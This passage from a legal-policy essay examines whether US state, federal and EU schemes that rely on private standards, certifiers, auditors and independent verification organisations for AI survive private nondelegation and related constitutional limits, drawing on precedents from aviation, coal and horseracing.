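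Colorado has now dropped that defence. Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no safe harbour for following either document. It does treat some companies as compliant if they obey other laws, such as the federal rules on notices to people refused credit. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the old text remains in the statute until then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use private frameworks as evidence of reasonable care, though no court would have to accept that evidence.

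Texas still has a safe harbour in its *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system with the intention of inciting people to harm themselves. A company is not liable for a violation it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of a federal document on generative AI risks, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

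Under the Texas defence, following a framework matters mostly to a company that found a problem internally and did not fix it within the 60 days that the attorney general must give every company before suing. A company that discovers a violation through testing, outside feedback or state agency guidelines can escape liability without following any framework. Penalties for a violation that a court considers uncurable run from $80,000 to $200,000.

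Whether these references delegate power to a private body depends partly on who writes the framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework and the generative AI profile that Texas cites. If NIST revises them, a federal agency changes the meaning of a state law. That may raise a question under the state's constitution about whether the state has given up lawmaking power, but the private nondelegation doctrine does not apply.

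Two private standards organisations based in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish ISO/IEC 42001. It describes how a company should manage AI risk, and private auditors sell certificates of compliance with it. The grammar of Colorado's law leaves unclear whether "latest version" also covered this standard. If it did, the two organisations could have changed the terms of a defence under Colorado law by revising the standard. Texas's reference to other "recognized" frameworks has a similar effect because it names neither an author nor an edition.

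A safe harbour for following a private standard is much easier to defend than a duty to follow it. If a statute requires every developer to follow ISO/IEC 42001, ISO and IEC decide what is lawful, but if following the standard only provides a defence, a developer can ignore it and comply with the statute in another way. Under both the Texas law and Colorado's 2024 law, public officials enforce the rules and are not bound by a private certifier's opinion. A challenge to a state law would have to rest on due process or the state's constitution.

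*Carter Coal* shows how the distinction could fail. Joining the coal code was nominally voluntary, but the tax on producers who stayed out left them little choice. An AI law that imposed ruinous liability on every developer without a private certificate would have much the same effect, though Texas's defence is far more modest than that.

### Aircraft designees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets private people make official safety decisions. By statute, it may delegate the tests and inspections needed for a certificate, and even the issuing of the certificate, to a qualified private person. Some of these designees are individuals, such as an engineer who approves the data showing that a wing bracket is strong enough, or an inspector who checks that a finished aircraft matches its approved design. Many designees work for the manufacturer whose products they assess.

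The FAA also delegates to whole companies, through Organization Designation Authorization. The company sets up a unit of employees who act for the FAA and follow an FAA-approved manual. Depending on the terms of its authorisation, the unit may find that parts of a design comply with safety rules or issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. The FAA itself decides whether to issue the type certificate, which approves a new design as a whole.

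On paper, the FAA has nearly complete control over its designees. It inspects their work and can withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. Anyone affected by a designee's action can ask the FAA to reconsider it. The FAA can also reconsider an action on its own initiative, and must change or reverse any action it finds unreasonable. The right to request reconsideration would partly answer Ho's objection to private vetoes, because an applicant rejected by a designee could ask a public official to review the decision.

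The Boeing 737 MAX showed how little this control can achieve in practice. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a bad reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had expanded the software's authority during development, and FAA engineers did not fully understand how it worked when the agency certified the aircraft.

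An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

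The Committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA reported undue pressure. It criticised the FAA too, because its managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. Delegation was therefore only part of the failure, since officials can also give way to a manufacturer.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects for its unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. The FAA cannot delegate a finding of compliance for critical features of large aircraft until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

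The FAA has used its power to take back delegated work, which it could do only because it still had inspectors who knew how to check an aircraft. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

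None of the 737 MAX findings suggest that the delegation was unconstitutional. The FAA had the final say and could have reviewed anything it wanted, and a court applying *Consumers' Research* would not ask how carefully it had used that power. Private nondelegation challenges usually come from regulated firms that say a private body was too strict. A manufacturer has no reason to sue over a lenient certifier, and passengers don't learn of the problem until an aircraft crashes. A private AI certifier could be lawful under the same conditions and still miss a dangerous model.

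### The European route

The European Union's AI Act uses both private standards and private certifiers. It imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, but states most of these duties in general terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards organisations to turn them into detailed technical standards. The two main organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations.

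If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The standard is then a "harmonised standard", and a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers. A provider may prove compliance another way, though this usually costs more and is riskier. A new edition doesn't carry the presumption until the Commission publishes a reference to it, so the EU avoids the open-ended reference that troubled Ho.

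Some systems also need a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Of the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only the biometric ones can require a notified body. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Such AI generally counts as high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment.

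| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
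| AI in regulated products such as lifts (Annex I) | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates back from the original ones. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The delay gives the standards organisations time to finish their work, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026). Outsiders find that work hard to follow, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU bodies, called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

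General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under a separate part of the Act. Their developers do not need a notified body's certificate, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them directly.

EU law has its own limit on delegation, from the 1958 case *Meroni*. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a levy that evened out the price of scrap metal. It left the calculations to two private-law bodies and admitted that it adopted their figures without being able to add anything to them. The Court of Justice annulled the High Authority's demand for payment from an Italian steel company. It held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it can strictly review, and may not delegate wide discretion.

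The facts of *Meroni* resemble those of *Consumers' Research*, in which a private company also calculated the figures for an industry levy, but the legal tests differ. Under *Meroni*, courts consider together how much discretion the private body has and how closely the institution supervises it. The US Supreme Court considers discretion under the intelligible principle test and supervision separately under the private nondelegation doctrine. A private body with wide discretion might therefore satisfy the American private doctrine, provided an agency approved its decisions, but fail *Meroni*.

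Harmonised standards for AI may test this limit, because writing them involves questions that are not purely technical, such as how accurate a hiring tool must be or how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. The best reply to this concern is that the Commission requests each standard and can refuse to publish it.

The Court of Justice relied on similar facts in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. It held that a harmonised standard for such stone is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. The Court stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, and that publication in the *Official Journal* gives the standard its legal effects. This resembles the reasoning in *Adkins*, where the coal boards proposed prices but a public commission determined them. But the Court did not decide whether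 a standard involving more discretion would satisfy *Meroni*.

Notified bodies would be harder to defend under the American test. National authorities can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, and the AI Act requires that its decisions be open to appeal. But no public official has to approve a certificate before it takes effect, and a refusal can keep a product off the market while an appeal is pending. An American version could copy the aviation statute and let anyone affected ask the agency to reconsider.

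The EU has had a failure comparable to the 737 MAX. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that EU law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise inspections or test devices. They had to investigate only if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

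## AI bills that rely on private auditors and regulators

No lawsuit or published opinion from a legislature's lawyers appears to have raised the private nondelegation doctrine against an AI law, so applying it to AI bills requires analogy. The constitutional limits depend on whether Congress or a state passes the law. State laws are not subject to the federal separation of powers, but they must satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause and the state's own constitution.

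### Limits on the states

The Supreme Court applied due process to private vetoes in two cases about neighbours, and struck down the rule in both. In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), the owners of two-thirds of the property along a block could require the city to impose a building line on the rest. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), a trustee who wanted to replace a home for elderly poor people with a larger one needed the written consent of the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet. The Court objected in *Roberge* that the neighbours could withhold consent "for selfish reasons or arbitrarily" and that nobody could review a refusal.

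A law that lets a private party object is easier to defend if the objection only starts an official process. California once let a car dealer delay a rival's opening nearby by filing a protest, which led to a hearing and a decision by a state board. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *New Motor Vehicle Board v. Orrin W. Fox Co.* (1978). A law that let an AI certifier keep a model off the market, without standards or an appeal, would be closer to the Seattle ordinance that let neighbours block a home for the elderly poor, which the Court struck down in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928).

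State constitutions vary more. Texas has one of the strictest doctrines and, as Volokh, in *The New Private-Regulation Skepticism*, explains, treats private delegates very differently from public ones. Its leading case, *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), concerned a non-profit that the legislature had created to wipe out a beetle that eats cotton. Growers elected the foundation's board and voted on its charges, and a state commissioner had to approve the programmes it spent money on. But its representatives could enter farms without permission, and a grower who fell far enough behind on payments had to destroy the crop. The Texas Supreme Court held the delegation unconstitutional after weighing eight factors:

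- whether state officials can meaningfully review the private body's actions
- whether the people it affects have adequate representation in its decisions
- whether it only makes rules or also applies them to particular people
- whether it has a financial or personal interest that may conflict with its public role
- whether it can define crimes or impose criminal penalties
- whether its power is narrow in duration, extent and subject
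- whether it has special qualifications for the task
- whether the legislature gave it sufficient standards

Texas courts may strike down a delegation to private parties even when officials have some power to review private decisions. Another state law let large landowners write their own water quality plans and escape conflicting city rules. A state agency could reject a plan only if it found that the plan would not reasonably achieve the law's goals. The court struck that law down too, in *FM Properties v. City of Austin* (2000).

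California is more permissive. Its courts ask whether the legislature settled the fundamental policy itself and whether something guards against abuse of the delegated power. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court approved a proposal for the city of Alhambra to tie its firefighters' pay to what Los Angeles paid. Los Angeles had to pay those wages itself, so it had no reason to inflate them, and the court accepted this as a safeguard. But in *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971), a California appeals court struck down a law that left it to timber owners to write logging rules.

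### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious plan for private AI regulation is the regulatory market, which Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that a self-regulating industry is not accountable to anyone.

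In one proposed scheme, the government sets required outcomes, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators, and every company covered must choose one and pay for its services. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcomes. They write the detailed requirements, check that their clients comply, and can penalise those that don't. The government monitors the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

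Setting outcomes and granting licences are government acts, so the private nondelegation doctrine mostly doesn't apply to them. The detailed requirements are more vulnerable, because a company must follow some licensed regulator's rules. If those rules take effect without an official's approval, the scheme lacks the feature that led the Court to uphold the phone charge in *Consumers' Research*. Penalties are riskier still, because a private regulator that could fine a developer or suspend its model at once would raise the question that divides the Fifth and Sixth Circuits over horseracing.

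Defenders of the scheme could answer that companies choose their regulator. A developer that dislikes one can go to another, so no single body has the veto that the Seattle neighbours had. This difference is real but limited, because the developer must still have a regulator. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court found a code coercive even though producers could formally refuse to join it.

Vague outcomes could also be a problem. Officials can compare private regulators by counting car crashes, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, they would have to judge each regulator's methods. If they left that judgment to the regulators, private bodies would be deciding how much risk the public must bear.

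### California's SB 813 and its successors

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a voluntary scheme similar to a regulatory market. Under the March 2025 version, California's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each organization seeking designation would submit a plan for auditing developers and setting standards. The Attorney General would decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" but could not modify it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

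A certificate would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the private body's decision to certify the software would prevent the family, who had no part in that decision, from recovering from the company or the developer.

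A designation would have lasted three years. The Attorney General could have revoked it earlier if, for instance, the plan was materially misleading, the body lost its independence, or a model it had certified caused significant harm. A coalition of opponents objected to the bill's "directive to privatize government regulatory authority" and said the bill gave the Attorney General too little direction. Their objection, which they presented as one of policy, closely resembles the constitutional one. Under California's test, a court would have had to decide whether the legislature had settled the fundamental policy even though it let private applicants propose what counted as adequate safety.

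McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The Attorney General would also write baseline requirements and conflict-of-interest rules. By January 2026 a new state commission was to designate the private bodies, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs would set standards and could withdraw a certificate at any time, and the commission could withdraw its approval of an IVO, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill*. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) adds that an IVO could "adopt regulations as necessary". That may have been a drafting slip, since the earlier amendments gave this job to the Attorney General. If it was intentional, it was the provision most open to a private nondelegation challenge in any version of the bill.

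The June 2026 version gave the job of writing standards to the commission and left IVOs to apply them. This would have removed much of the delegation problem but created others. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every use of AI. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission's standards had to go through the state's normal rulemaking procedure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

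The governor signed a much smaller law on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to draw up criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them by 2028. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates neither a commission nor a certificate for AI models, and no developer has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law has the state vouch for auditors' competence but gives them almost no governmental power.

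Ohio's House Bill 628, introduced in December 2025, is closer to what McNerney first proposed. The Attorney General would license IVOs, and developers could choose whether to seek verification. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) explains that an IVO's plan must define the "acceptable" level of risk, which the Attorney General approves when granting the licence. The IVO could later change its tests and technical requirements. The changes would take effect as soon as it notified the Attorney General, who would have six months to reject them. In horseracing, by contrast, the FTC must approve changes before they take effect.

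Under Ohio's bill, verification would create a presumption against liability for the risks that the IVO was licensed to check. To overcome it, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that misconduct listed in the bill caused the injury. The listed misconduct includes recklessness and misleading the IVO, but not ordinary carelessness.

A similar law in Texas would satisfy some of the *Lewellen* factors but not others. IVOs would be experts with no criminal powers, but they would apply their own requirements to particular companies, probably for a fee, and official review of changes would come late. The best defence is that developers can ignore the scheme, although an injured person can't. Still, legislatures have wide freedom to change the rules of liability, and a challenge on that person's behalf would be novel.

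Other states have moved more cautiously. Fathom (2026), the organisation that sponsored SB 813, reports that Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026 and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot programme.

### Audits that the law requires

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It covers large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

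Each year an outside auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary. The auditor has no power to approve a model, so even a damning report does not block one by itself, and public officials have to decide how to respond.

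A challenger could mainly attack compulsory access. Illinois entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, and Duncan treated private investigation as an exercise of executive power in the horseracing case. But the developer picks its own auditor, and an auditor who is refused access has to rely on the state to enforce the law. Financial auditing is a reassuring precedent. Since the 1930s, federal law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent accountants audit their accounts. A bad opinion can keep those shares off the market, because the SEC generally won't accept accounts that the auditor says are wrong. But the SEC makes that decision, and it has final authority over the accounting rules.

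Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a more elaborate bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has two tiers for large developers, based on revenue and AI development spending measured over three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need an annual compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO.

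The IVO would assess whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This question is far more open than any the FCC's contractor had to answer. But only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

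This division of labour follows *Adkins* closely, but the IVO's power over corrective action is less clear. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires licence applicants to propose a procedure for "prescribing" corrections, but its clause on losing the licence refers to corrections that the IVO "recommended". If a developer could be fined for ignoring a correction that no official had approved, the IVO would in effect be making binding rules. The bill should make clear that corrections are advice until the government adopts them.

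The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on auditing frontier developers, including Illinois's. Federal constitutional limits would then matter much more than the Texas or California tests.

Some private evaluators already work inside AI companies without any law requiring it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to what employees have. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic grants this access voluntarily, so no governmental power is being delegated and the doctrine does not apply.

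Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he called for qualified third parties to test powerful models and compared this system to the FAA. He wrote that the release of a model that failed high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would give the government the power to block risky training. The November plan therefore resembles the FRONTIER Act more than a regulatory market, provided that officials can disagree with the testers. A statute that required every release to meet a private pass mark would restore the private veto.

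### When a developer is refused a certificate

Suppose a private body examines a model and concludes that the developer has not done enough to stop people using it to make biological weapons. The developer thinks the body's tests are badly designed. What happens next depends heavily on the scheme:

| Scheme | Effect of the private body's conclusion | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The developer may be unable to release the model lawfully | Change regulator, or appeal if the statute allows it |
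| SB 813, March 2025 | It can release the model but has no special defence | Try another designated body |
| Ohio HB 628 | It can release the model but has no presumption in its favour | Try another licensed body |
| SB 813 as signed | None directly, because there is no certificate | Hire another auditor or none |
| Illinois audit law | State officials can read any finding that the developer broke the law | Contest any action that the state brings |
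| FRONTIER Act | If the risk is imminent, the IVO refers it to the Secretary | Seek a hearing and then go to court if the Secretary issues an order |
| Voluntary evaluation | The evaluator may publish its criticism | Publish a reply |

Only the regulatory market clearly gives the developer a strong private nondelegation claim. Switching to another private regulator may not help the developer much. Fathom told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify under SB 813. If they all used similar tests, the developer would get the same answer from each. A regulatory market should therefore let developers appeal to an agency that can review the model afresh and overrule the private regulator. The release could stay on hold during the appeal if officials, rather than the private regulator, had decided that the risk justified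 it.

Maisva describes no appeal for a developer that fails verification in Ohio. This matters less because the developer only misses out on a legal advantage it did not have before. Still, an official appeal would be easy to add and would help if customers or insurers began to insist on verification.

### Speed, expertise and who pays

Supporters of IVOs argue that officials cannot keep up with AI. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes this argument and says nobody should trust the industry to "grade its own homework". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), written for a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, calls private bodies "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". But some of this agility comes from leaving out the official approval that makes private regulation lawful. For example,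 an Ohio IVO could tighten its tests in a day because no official would have to agree first.

Approval need not be very slow. The FTC has 60 days to decide on a horseracing rule, and an AI agency could have a shorter deadline for urgent changes. The agency would need staff who understood what they were approving. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to license the IVOs. The center's current budget is $15 million. Supervising private experts would still probably cost less than replacing them.

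The supply of experts is also uncertain. In a letter opposing another California bill, four business groups described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent", without settled procedures or rules of conduct. The groups had an interest in making that claim, but the field does have few accepted standards, and Illinois will require audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards".

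Supporters also point out that the government can revoke a bad regulator's licence. This may keep private bodies careful, but it is a poor substitute for reviewing their decisions. Revoking a licence does not by itself undo a wrongful refusal or compensate anyone harmed by a model that should have failed. In Ohio, one ground for revocation is that a verified model has already caused the kind of harm the IVO was meant to prevent.

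Critics worry most about auditors' financial incentives. The Senate committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. California's final law lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would bar a compliance auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, and would require Congress's audit office to report annually on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These rules are useful, but a company could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

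The June draft would have further weakened the incentives by making IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Anthropic's policy framework suggests that the government fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them. That would address the problem more directly, especially if the agency also assigned evaluators to developers.
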